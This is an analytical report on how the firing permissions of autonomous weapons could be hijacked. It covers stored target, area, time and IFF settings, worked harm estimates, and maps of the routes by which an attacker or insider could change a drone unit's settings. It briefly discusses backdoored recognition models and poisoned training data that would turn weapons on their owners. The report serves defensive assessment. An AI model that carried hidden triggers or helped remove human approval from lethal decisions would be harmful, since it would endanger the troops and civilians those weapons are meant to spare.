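# Securing the firing permissions of autonomous weapons against adversaries and insiders

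## What a firing permission is and how it could be turned on friendly forces

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some loitering drones and naval mines can do this, as can certain air defence systems in their automatic modes. Most of these weapons have software, on board or in a command post, that stores limits on what kind of target they may fire at without a person's approval, in which area and between which hours, and which forces they must leave alone. Together, these stored settings make up the weapon's firing permission.

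A missile works the same way whichever side it hits, so the firing permission settings matter a great deal. A takeover is an unauthorised change to the firing permission, or to the software that applies it, so that the weapon serves someone else's purpose. The change might come from an enemy who has broken into a network, or from an insider, meaning a person or company with legitimate access to the weapon, its software or its commands. Because weapons of one type tend to run the same software, a change that works on one may work on all of them.

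### Three degrees of human control

How much a changed permission matters depends on how much a person still does before the weapon fires. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Other autonomous weapons lack that safeguard. People in the field speak of a human in the loop (a person approves each shot), on the loop (a person can halt the weapon) and out of the loop (nobody can intervene in time).

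An operator who has only half a second to press a stop button is on the loop in name only. The same problem affects approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group ARI, proposed that US law require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, because with less time the operator becomes a rubber stamp. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, where operators have the least time to decide.

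The same hardware can operate under different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Where a software setting enforces the degree of human control, that setting is part of the firing permission, and someone who can edit the permission can remove the human from the decision.

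The settings also need not be stored in the weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which assigns targets to many drones at once should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This raises a security concern because one such program could hold the firing permission for hundreds of weapons.

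### The parts of the permission

The oldest part is the weapons control status, an order that tells a unit how sure it must be of a target before firing. The U.S. Army sets out three levels in its 2022 manual on short-range air defence. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

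Changing the status from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" allows a unit to fire at aircraft it cannot identify, which could include a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares the status for a particular area and time. Soldiers in a crewed unit know the order and can question it, but an autonomous weapon needs the status as a stored value.

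A firing permission also limits the types of target a weapon may attack. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes how American designers have set this limit. The weapon compares what it senses with a library of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US fielded in 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. As a further protection, separate from the mine itself, friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and kept away.

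The permitted area and the time window limit how much a weapon can encounter. The LOCAAS, a small American munition, shows why these limits matter. It was designed to fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because, according to CNAS, leaders judged the risk of hitting the wrong target too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. The 2023 directive addresses the same concern by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.

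The friendly-force exclusion is the rule and supporting data that stop a weapon from engaging its own side. The data may come from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio challenge that friendly equipment answers, or from agreed procedures, such as an altitude or corridor that only friendly aircraft use.

Finally, the automatic-engagement rules determine what the weapon may attack without requesting approval and what it does when it cannot request it. Under Army air defence doctrine, a crewed firing unit that loses all contact with headquarters switches to autonomous operation and makes engagement decisions under the latest rules of engagement it received. If a machine did the same, the last stored permission would stay in force for as long as the link was down, even if an unauthorized person had written it.

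### Aegis and Patriot

Two air defence systems from the 1980s illustrate these rules. Aegis protects US Navy ships, and Patriot protects ground forces and bases. CNAS describes both as supervised systems with an automatic mode, built for raids with too many aircraft or missiles for human operators to handle one by one. Both can return to human control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. The 2023 directive requires no special senior approval for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack and that fire at equipment, not people.

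Public accounts of Patriot describe the mechanism in more detail than those of Aegis. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, engagement can be set to automatic or semiautomatic, and identification can be set separately to automatic or manual. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, the psychologist John Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, called it one of the first American tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

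According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar detects and tracks an object, and the system labels it unknown, friendly or hostile. Once an object is labeled hostile, the weapons control computer may send a launch command to a launcher. When both functions are automatic, software assigns the label and acts on it, and the crew's role is to notice and stop mistakes. A wrong label can kill friendly forces even without tampering. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, though no enemy had touched the software. A person who could rewrite the rules for assigning labels could turn the system on friendly aircraft without touching the launcher.

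### One drone, from order to shot

An imaginary patrol drone helps show the weak points. All figures are illustrative. The drone guards a six-by-three-kilometre strip of land on the east bank of a river. Both armies drive an armoured vehicle called model A. Only the enemy drives model B, and only the drone's own side drives model C.

A commander orders the patrol. An operator enters the order in a mission file, and the ground station adds a digital signature, which shows that the file came from the holder of a key and that nobody has altered it. The drone checks the signature, stores the settings and takes off at 22:00. At 01:10 its camera picks up a vehicle, and its software matches the image to model A. The vehicle is inside the strip and the time is inside the window. The drone sends an IFF challenge and gets no answer, so the software labels the vehicle hostile. The status is tight, which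 allows fire at hostile targets, and no rule requires the drone to ask permission at this spot, so it fires.

Every check must pass before the weapon fires, so any one of them can prevent the shot. For some friendly troops, though, only one check would prevent it.

| Setting | As ordered | One change | Own forces who become eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Tight | Free | Any vehicle in the strip with a dead transponder, whatever its model |
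| Target types | Models A and B count as enemy | Add model C | Model C vehicles in the strip with dead transponders |
| Permitted area | East bank only | Move the edge across the river | A company in model A vehicles on the west bank, transponders off |
| Time window | 22:00 to 04:00 | Extend to 06:00 | A relief column in model A vehicles, crossing at 05:00 under radio silence |
| Friendly-force exclusion | Never fire on a vehicle that answers IFF | Delete the valid codes | A column in model A vehicles, crossing at 01:00 and answering correctly |
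| Automatic-engagement rules | Ask first in the southernmost kilometre | Never ask | Scouts in model A vehicles there, whom the operator would have recognised |

All six are loosening changes, which widen what a weapon may fire at. Tightening changes, which narrow it, do not turn a weapon on its owners, but they can still do harm. For example, an enemy could disarm the guard drone by setting it to weapons hold before an attack.

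The first row depends on the designers' choice to let weapons free lift this drone's need for a match with an enemy model. If they had kept the target library as a separate check, as CNAS describes for American weapons, weapons free alone would expose only those friendly model A vehicles whose model the software could not quite determine, and the attacker would need a second change to expose the rest. Several checks protect most friendly troops at once. For a company parked on the west bank at noon with its transponders on, an attacker has to defeat the area limit, the time limit and the transponder exclusion. These checks add less protection if all three are in one mission file, because whoever can rewrite one line can probably rewrite the others.

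### What counts as a takeover

The same company could die in other ways. The Department of Defense directive classes most of them as "failure", a term that covers human error, coding errors, malfunctions, cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Any of these can lead to what the department calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or things that commanders never meant to target. The broad category makes sense for a safety target, but for security purposes it groups together problems that need different solutions.

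Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone computes its position as several kilometres east of where it is. The company on the west bank now appears to be inside the strip. This is called spoofing, and it makes the weapon err without changing its settings. Or suppose a friendly model A vehicle drives through the strip at 01:00 with a transponder that failed an hour earlier. The drone follows its orders and destroys the vehicle because of the malfunction. Or suppose a staff officer misreads the relief column's timetable and orders the window extended to 06:00, which the officer has the authority to do. The stored value is then identical to the one in the table and differs only in the authority behind it, so even a perfect lock on the settings would have allowed the change.

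The test for a takeover is whether the weapon's settings and software match what the responsible commander approved. This test usually works, but it can miss two kinds of takeover. In the first, an insider who is entitled to change the settings does so to benefit an enemy, and the paperwork may look flawless. The second uses a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in software or a trained model that a chosen trigger sets off. If a supplier planted the backdoor before the approval, the weapon still matches the approved version. Both cases count as takeovers because nobody with authority agreed to what the weapon would do.

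The other reason to keep the categories apart is scale. Someone who spoofs a drone's navigation usually has to reach that particular drone with a transmitter during the attack, while a changed setting can spread to many drones through a routine update.

### An old worry with new weapons

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, described the danger at a conference in 2015. According to VICE's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked*, his examples ranged from spoofing, or feeding a drone a false GPS location, to "ultimate co-option," which meant "recoding all American systems as Chinese systems." Such recoding would take over the friendly-force exclusion across a whole arsenal. Singer added that a computer would carry out an order like this, which a human would question. A year later, the defence analyst Paul Scharre built a risk analysis around damage potential,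 the harm a weapon could do between the start of a failure and its correction.

At the same conference the engineer Missy Cummings said that the technology was "not even close" to autonomous killing machines in the popular sense. That was a fair reason then to treat the danger as a future one, but it no longer is. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but near the end of its flight it selected its own aim point, most likely the propane tanks, because its makers had trained it to recognise and strike such tanks.

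This drone is relevant because of how it stored its instructions, although nobody hijacked it and, as far as anyone knows, it was doing what its owners wanted. Its onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial module that costs a few hundred dollars. The contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read part of a firing permission: the terrain images the drone steered by and the code that showed which objects it would attack. Reading these files does not by itself let an adversary change the copies in other drones, but an adversary who has read them knows what there is to change. The drones also had no antennas, so nobody could tamper with them by radio in flight or call them back.

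The attack was probably not the first killing of this kind. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, told the Times only that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met. If those were their only instructions, their firing permission barely restricted the types of target, and their own side's safety depended on where they flew. Ukraine has since tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Digital Trends' summary of the same Times investigation.

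American doctrine is changing too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV also carried. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, but it anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is describing a possible future. In that future, the person who might have noticed that the target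 was a friendly column would no longer approve the shot, but would only watch it or perhaps learn of it afterward. The stored settings would then be the last check.

The rules for approving such weapons are also unsettled. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build autonomous systems and supply them across the US forces. He wanted "both quality and quantity", according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Quantity means many weapons running the same software, so a takeover that works on one could reach the others.

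## Estimating how likely and how damaging a takeover would be

The risk from a takeover depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do before someone stopped it. The harm is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on things the military already knows, such as how many weapons are in the field and how many rounds each carries. The likelihood is much more open to dispute because it depends on an adversary's skill and patience.

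### What goes into damage potential

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wrote that a weapon's potential for damage depends on how hazardous its task is, how long a failure lasts before it is corrected, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that hunts people puts civilians at more risk than one that hunts tanks or radars.

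The time to correction depends mostly on the operator's role. If a person approves every shot, the weapon waits after each one, and the operator can stop approving. If a person only supervises, they must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and get a command through, which can take a long time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators in a control room with about 2,000 alarms needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. If nobody is supervising, the failure lasts until the weapon runs out of ammunition or finishes its mission.

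Scharre's last factor is the number of identical weapons operating at once. Because identical weapons share their flaws, he advised militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type.

### Four ways to attack a radar

To show how much these properties matter, Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars. He supposed that all four used the same targeting software, which mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

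The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already knows about or suspects. A faulty HARM can hit the wrong target only if that target enters its narrow field of view during those minutes, and an operator who sees the mistake can stop launching more. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Like the HARM, it destroys at most one target, but it has much longer to find a wrong one, and the operator may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

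The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that can fire several missiles and return to base. One sends its controller an image of each target and waits for approval, so a person can halt the attack after the first bad shot. The other fires without approval. It might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre's comparison works well for accidents, but a takeover complicates it. If only a stored setting makes the third drone wait for approval, an attacker who can edit the firing permission can turn it into the fourth. The owner would then face the damage potential of an unsupervised weapon after planning for that of a supervised one.

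### Copied mistakes

Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would all make exactly the same mistake, but thousands of copies of a program could.

Suppose that 50 gun crews decide independently whether to fire, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a particular friendly column for the enemy. An average of 0.5 crews will make the mistake. The chance that five or more do so is about 1 in 7,000, and the chance that all 50 do is negligible. If the crews are replaced with 50 copies of one program, which has a 1 in 100 chance of containing that mistake, the average is still 0.5, but the chance that all 50 weapons fire on the column rises to 1 in 100.

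Real crews are less independent than this. In 2003 a Patriot crew approved the shot that destroyed a British Tornado because they accepted the system's wrong label for the aircraft. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews with the same training can share a bad habit. Even so, crews could see that something had gone wrong and stop firing.

Vignard gave the same warning about shared code in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute. The obvious remedy is to use different software in different weapons, but programs from different suppliers may interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and testing all the combinations is slow and expensive. Vignard's civilian example is a pair of online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology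 textbook cost more than $23 million. A similar interaction between weapons could itself cause friendly fire.

Vignard also warned that flaws in autonomous weapons may go unnoticed for longer, because operators are further from the weapon and interact with it less. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet software, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it. A military could build and field many weapons in that time.

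### A worked example

A simple formula brings most of these factors together:

harm = N × min(M, rT) × p

N is the number of weapons an attacker has taken over, and M is the number of shots each one carries. Each weapon fires r times a minute for T minutes, until somebody stops it. The term min(M, rT) is the smaller of M and rT, since a weapon can't fire more shots than it carries. The probability that a shot hits a friendly target is p.

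In an example with illustrative figures, 50 weapons have four shots each and fire once every two minutes (r = 0.5), and each shot has a 30 percent chance of hitting a friendly target. If the owner stops them after six minutes, each has fired three shots, for a total of 150 shots and, on average, 45 hits on friendly targets.

| Case | Weapons taken over | Minutes until stopped | Shots per weapon | Friendly targets hit |
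|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| Faster stop | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Takeover confined to two weapons | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Both measures | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| No stop at all | 50 | 8 or more | 4 | 60 |

Limiting how many weapons an attacker can take over reduces the damage more in this example than stopping the attack quickly, because it cuts the number of weapons by a factor of 25, while the faster stop cuts the attacker's time in control by a factor of six. The limit also has to be in place before the attack, whereas a fast stop depends on somebody noticing the attack and on a stop command that the attacker hasn't disabled.

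In the last row, the stop command comes too late to save anyone, because the magazines are empty after eight minutes and the operator takes ten to react. Carrying more ammunition would make no difference in the starting case, but it would lead to many more hits if the response were slow. With 12 shots each and nobody to stop them, the same 50 weapons would score 180 hits.

The formula counts all hits equally, even though a hit on a troop carrier is worse than a hit on an empty truck. It also assumes that p stays constant, although friendly forces would scatter or take cover once the shooting started. p also accounts for the weapon's range, because a weapon that can travel further is more likely to find someone to hit.

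A bigger problem with using accident figures is that malfunctions happen at random moments, when there may be no friendly troops nearby, whereas an attacker can wait until a column is passing. The owner should therefore estimate p for the worst hour of the operation rather than an average one.

### The weapons that nobody dares to use

A takeover can also do harm after the firing stops. Vignard imagined an adversary turning an autonomous weapon on the forces that deployed it. Apart from the physical destruction, she expected a "debilitating loss of trust", and thought a military might ground the whole class of weapon while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

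Something like this happened on a small scale in 2003, without any attacker. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby to stop them firing automatically. The day after the incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. A little over a week later, a battery reacted to a false missile track. Its operator switched it from standby to ready, apparently not realising or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically, and it launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

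In the worked example, confining a takeover to two weapons reduces the expected hits to 1.8, but the owner may still ground the other 48 because it can't yet tell whether they are safe. If those weapons were guarding a front line, their absence could lead to more deaths than the friendly fire did. An enemy might therefore stage a small takeover just before an offensive, mainly to get the remaining weapons switched off. The harm from grounding depends on how quickly investigators can show that the other weapons haven't been compromised.

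### From complex software to hackable weapons

One argument that takeovers are likely starts from the strongest case for autonomous weapons. Human soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some disobey orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that armed robots could do better if they had an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any attack that would violate them.

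Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, replied that such software would have to be very complex. To judge the consequences of a shot, it must work out which facts are relevant and ignore the rest. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Klincewicz borrowed an example from Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to fetch its battery from a room that contains a bomb. The first version pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. The second version tries to deduce every consequence of moving the wagon, including the effect on the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off before it finishes.

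A weapon also has to recognise what it sees, for example that a person in civilian clothes is carrying a bomb. Klincewicz thought no simple algorithm could solve either problem. Complex software tends to have more bugs, and some bugs are security holes, so the weapons that could behave most ethically would also be the easiest to hack. He concluded that the consequences of hacked weapons far outweigh the advantage of weapons that always follow orders.

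Figures that Scharre collected support the claim that more complex software tends to have more bugs. Ordinary commercial software has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which would mean between 2,000 and 10,000 errors even at the rates that rigorous testing achieves. NASA eliminated almost all errors from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it.

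The earlier and later steps of the argument are weaker. Many autonomous weapons aren't designed to make ethical judgements. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia only had to recognise propane tanks. Modern recognition software also learns from examples, so much of its complexity is in learned numbers, and error rates per thousand lines of code are of little use for estimating flaws in those. The later steps are weak because most bugs are useless to an attacker. A takeover requires a flaw that an outsider can reach and that leads to the firing permission. Such flaws are probably common, since a 2014 Pentagon review found significant vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system it tested, but an attacker still has to find one and use it at the right moment.

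### Why subversion is often slow, weak or hard to control

*The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 paper by Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, classes hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits flaws in an adversary's system and uses that system against its owner. This is harder than it sounds, because the attacker has to find a flaw in something that other people designed, exploit it unseen, gain control and keep it until the damage is done. If the victim notices before then, the remedy is often simple. Maschmeyer's summary for Lawfare lists revoking the stolen credentials, patching the flaw and removing the malware.

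Subversion has three constraints. It is slow because attackers have to study an unfamiliar system before they can manipulate it. It is often weak because attackers are more likely to be noticed as they enter more machines. Attackers also have limited control because they understand only parts of the system, which may react in ways they didn't expect. Improving speed, strength or control usually makes the other two worse. For instance, an attacker in a hurry makes more mistakes, and one who wants precise effects needs more time and fewer targets.

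Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all of which he attributed to hackers with Russian sponsorship.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours, but backups restored them before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes, and an attempt at lasting damage failed |
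| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware disabled some 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, most of them in Russia |

Only NotPetya had a measurable strategic effect, cutting Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent, and its makers lost control of it. The 2016 operation failed to do lasting damage partly because the hackers entered network addresses in the wrong order. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was far more precise and took about five years to develop.

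A weapon should be harder to subvert than an accounting program, because fewer people have access to it and its details are secret. An attacker would also want many weapons to fire at the right people on the day of the battle. According to Maschmeyer's theory, this combination of scale, control and timing is the hardest to achieve.

But some of the reasons those operations achieved so little don't apply to weapons. Ukrainian engineers ended the blackouts by switching to manual control, and the grid then worked as before, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The Kyiv blackout failed because it lasted only 75 minutes, while in the worked example all the damage takes six minutes. An attacker may also need less control, because if the captured weapons are deep in their owner's territory, almost anything they hit will serve the attacker's purpose. And slow preparation is less of an obstacle to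 a state that starts years before a war. Maschmeyer himself named rivalry between nuclear powers that expect an eventual military confrontation as one of two settings where cyber operations are most likely to succeed.

Critics have also questioned how general the theory is. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trilemma and becomes less effective as its goal becomes more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks blamed the slowness of American operations on organisation, arguing that US Cyber Command inherited a patient intelligence culture from the National Security Agency and that the technology doesn't require operations to take weeks or months. If that is right, an adversary could become faster by reorganising.

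Maschmeyer was more worried about autonomous weapons than readers of his general theory might expect. In his conference paper *Subverting Skynet* (2022), he argued that adversaries could turn these weapons against their makers by manipulating the algorithm during design or poisoning the training data. They could also alter the physical objects a weapon responds to, which is a form of spoofing rather than a takeover. He saw no adequate technical fix at the time. The alternatives were counterintelligence or keeping human forces strong enough to defeat rogue weapons, and both give up some of the advantage the weapons were meant to provide.

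### Soldiers err and defect too

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that people are no safer than the machines. Two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft, and human error contributed to both. Soldiers also change sides, and some have deliberately shot their comrades.

The reply is a serious objection to Klincewicz, who has to show that hacking would do more harm than better discipline would prevent. Suppose that a human error causes one friendly hit and a takeover causes 45, as in the worked example. Autonomous weapons would then reduce friendly hits on average if they prevented more than 45 such errors for every takeover. They might do so if their software were good and takeovers were rare.

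But an average doesn't show how quickly the losses occur. Losing 45 in six minutes could decide a battle, even though an army can absorb the same number of losses from mistakes spread over a long war. Scharre noted that the Patriot shootdowns, though tragic, did not change the course of the war. Soldiers can also question an order to attack their own side, a protection Singer pointed to. Autonomous weapons are attractive because they obey reliably, but that obedience is a weakness once somebody else can give the orders.

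Maschmeyer's constraints apply to spies as well as hackers. Recruiting people takes time, each new recruit may talk, and agents under pressure behave erratically. To subvert 50 gun crews, an enemy would have to persuade people in every crew, any of whom could report the approach. Malware copies itself, and Maschmeyer accepts that this gives cyber operations a larger scale than traditional subversion. Replacing crews with identical software therefore makes it much easier to subvert many weapons at once, even if subverting the first remains hard.

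### What AI-assisted hacking changes

The operations Maschmeyer studied date from 2014 to 2017, when people did most of the work. Automation can take over part of that work, which reduces the effort each attempt takes. In 2017 Vignard described automatic exploit generation, in which a program looks for bugs in other software and writes working attacks on them.

Cheaper attempts can raise an attacker's overall chance of success even if each attempt is no more likely to work than before. Suppose each attempt to break into a weapons supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting in. If the cost per attempt falls to a tenth, the same budget buys 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to about 63 percent. These figures are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, because a defender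 who notices one can block others like it.

In Maschmeyer's terms, AI should mainly ease the constraint on speed, by doing some of the slow work of studying an unfamiliar system. It helps less with secrecy, because a thousand attempts are easier to detect than ten. It also does not give an attacker a copy of a secret weapon to practise on. The added risk is therefore probably greatest for the ordinary computers around a weapon, such as those of suppliers, maintenance firms and the offices that prepare software updates.

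Defenders can use the same tools. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines had to find and patch software flaws within seconds, work that usually took months. The team behind the winning program, Mayhem, later received a Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software. A defender also has the source code, which an outside attacker usually lacks, and can search it before the weapon enters service.

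After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a patch, test that it doesn't disrupt the weapon's behaviour and install it on every unit. Vignard asked whether operators could patch or recall a weapon on a long mission with limited communications, or at least make it shut down safely. If they can't, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it until the weapon returns.

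## Finding every route by which the permission can be changed

To protect a firing permission, its owner first needs to list the places where somebody could change it. These include the weapon's memory and the sources of the values stored there, perhaps a mission file that an operator prepared using maps from a removable drive. An attacker who alters the file or the drive could change the permission without touching the weapon.

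### Working back from the shot

An assessor can start at the moment of firing and work backwards. The patrol drone on the river checks six settings before it shoots. For each setting, and for the software that applies the settings, the assessor asks where the drone stores it, how it got there and where that copy came from, and continues back to the person who chose the value. At each step, the assessor notes who can write to that location and what would block or expose a wrong change. The map should include every possible route, even those the regulations forbid, such as a technician's laptop that can overwrite the target list.

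The ground station sent the drone its time window of 22:00 to 04:00 in a signed mission file. The operator there had built the file from a template on a planning computer, where a staff officer had typed in the hours from the commander's order. The digital signature protects the file only between the ground station and the drone. If somebody had altered the hours in the template beforehand, the ground station would still have signed the file.

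*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (as the Pentagon now calls itself), has required American weapons programmes to follow a similar procedure since February. A working group examines the weapon's design documents, components, connections and supply chains, and diagrams the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could put data in or get it out. The group also identifies the functions the mission can't do without. It then looks for paths from the entry points to those functions, partly through a wargame with operators, design engineers and people who play the attacker. The group must update the analysis as the weapon, its mission or the threat changes.

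Operators and maintainers are useful in such a wargame because they know how people actually handle a weapon, whereas drawings show only how people are supposed to handle it. They may know, for example, about a spare laptop in the workshop that the drawings omit.

Some routes are easy to overlook. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes several. Radio and radar receivers take in data from outside, so an attacker could get in through them. A system with no internet connection can still pick up malware from a USB device or a compact disc. Several programme officials had told the office's auditors that their weapons were more secure than other computers, noting that weapons typically had no direct internet connection.

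The Pentagon sorts the people who might use these routes by their access. An insider, such as a technician, has a login and physical access. A near-sider, such as a visitor touring a warship, has no login but can reach the equipment. A remote user has neither. An assessor who thinks only about foreign hackers will overlook insiders and near-siders.

### A map of one drone unit

Suppose the patrol drone belongs to a unit with 50 drones and five ground stations, each of which runs ten drones. The details and numbers in the table are illustrative. The last column shows how many drones a single change could reach, which is N in the harm formula.

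| Place | What it stores, carries or applies | Who can write to it | What checks a change | Drones within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's console | The settings for each patrol, and the key that signs mission files | Operators on shift and one administrator | A password. The console signs whatever the operator enters | 10 |
| Radio link | Short orders that change the weapons control status in flight | Anyone who holds the unit's radio key | The drone accepts any order that uses the key | 50 |
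| Mission-planning computer | Maps, permitted areas and templates for mission files | Four planners, and anyone who can plug in a drive | An officer reads a printed summary of the file | 50 |
| Maintenance laptop | The day's IFF codes, and access to every stored setting | Six technicians and a visiting contractor | A shared password, with no log of changes | 50, one at a time |
| Software update | The program that applies all the settings | The manufacturer's release team | The manufacturer's digital signature | Every drone of the type |
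| Supplier | The model that recognises vehicles | The supplier's engineers | A test on sample images | Every drone of the type |
| Captured drone | Copies of the settings, the software and the radio key | Whoever holds it | Nothing, once the enemy has opened it | 1, or 50 through the radio key |

The drones in this unit take settings from signed mission files, but they also accept unsigned orders by radio. The designers wanted commanders to be able to change the weapons control status quickly, so a drone will accept a short order from anyone who has the radio key, which all 50 drones share. An assessor who checked only the mission files might miss this route.

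The captured drone contains the radio key, and until the unit replaces that key, the enemy may be able to send orders to the other 49 drones. GAO calls this vulnerability chaining, in which an attacker combines weaknesses that would each be a low or moderate risk alone. An assessor who scores each row separately will miss the combined risk, because losing one drone out of 50 looks like a small problem.

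A software update can affect more than any setting the unit controls. The program on the drone determines whether it checks a signature and obeys the area limit, so whoever writes the program can make the drone ignore settings that are still correct in its memory. The unit can't inspect the program. It can verify the manufacturer's signature on the update, but that proves only where the update came from, not whether someone altered it before the manufacturer signed it.

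Each of these routes exists for a reason, so the unit can't simply close them. Even the Russian drones that flew without antennas, and so had no radio link to attack, needed a way for their makers to load terrain images and target-recognition code. The unit can improve the checks on these routes, for instance by requiring a signature on status orders or a second person's approval at the console.

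GPS spoofing is not in the table because it doesn't change any settings. The assessor needs a separate list of the outside signals the drone relies on.

### What testers found on real weapons

The most detailed public evidence about real weapons is still GAO's 2018 review. GAO read reports of cyber tests that military teams ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could have compromised their missions.

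Several results match rows of the drone unit's table. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. One weapon kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed to keep out insiders and near-siders. Another weapon gave each user access only to what their job required, but its internal communications were unencrypted. A regular user could therefore read an administrator's password and log in with it, so a map that listed "administrators only" for that weapon would have been wrong.

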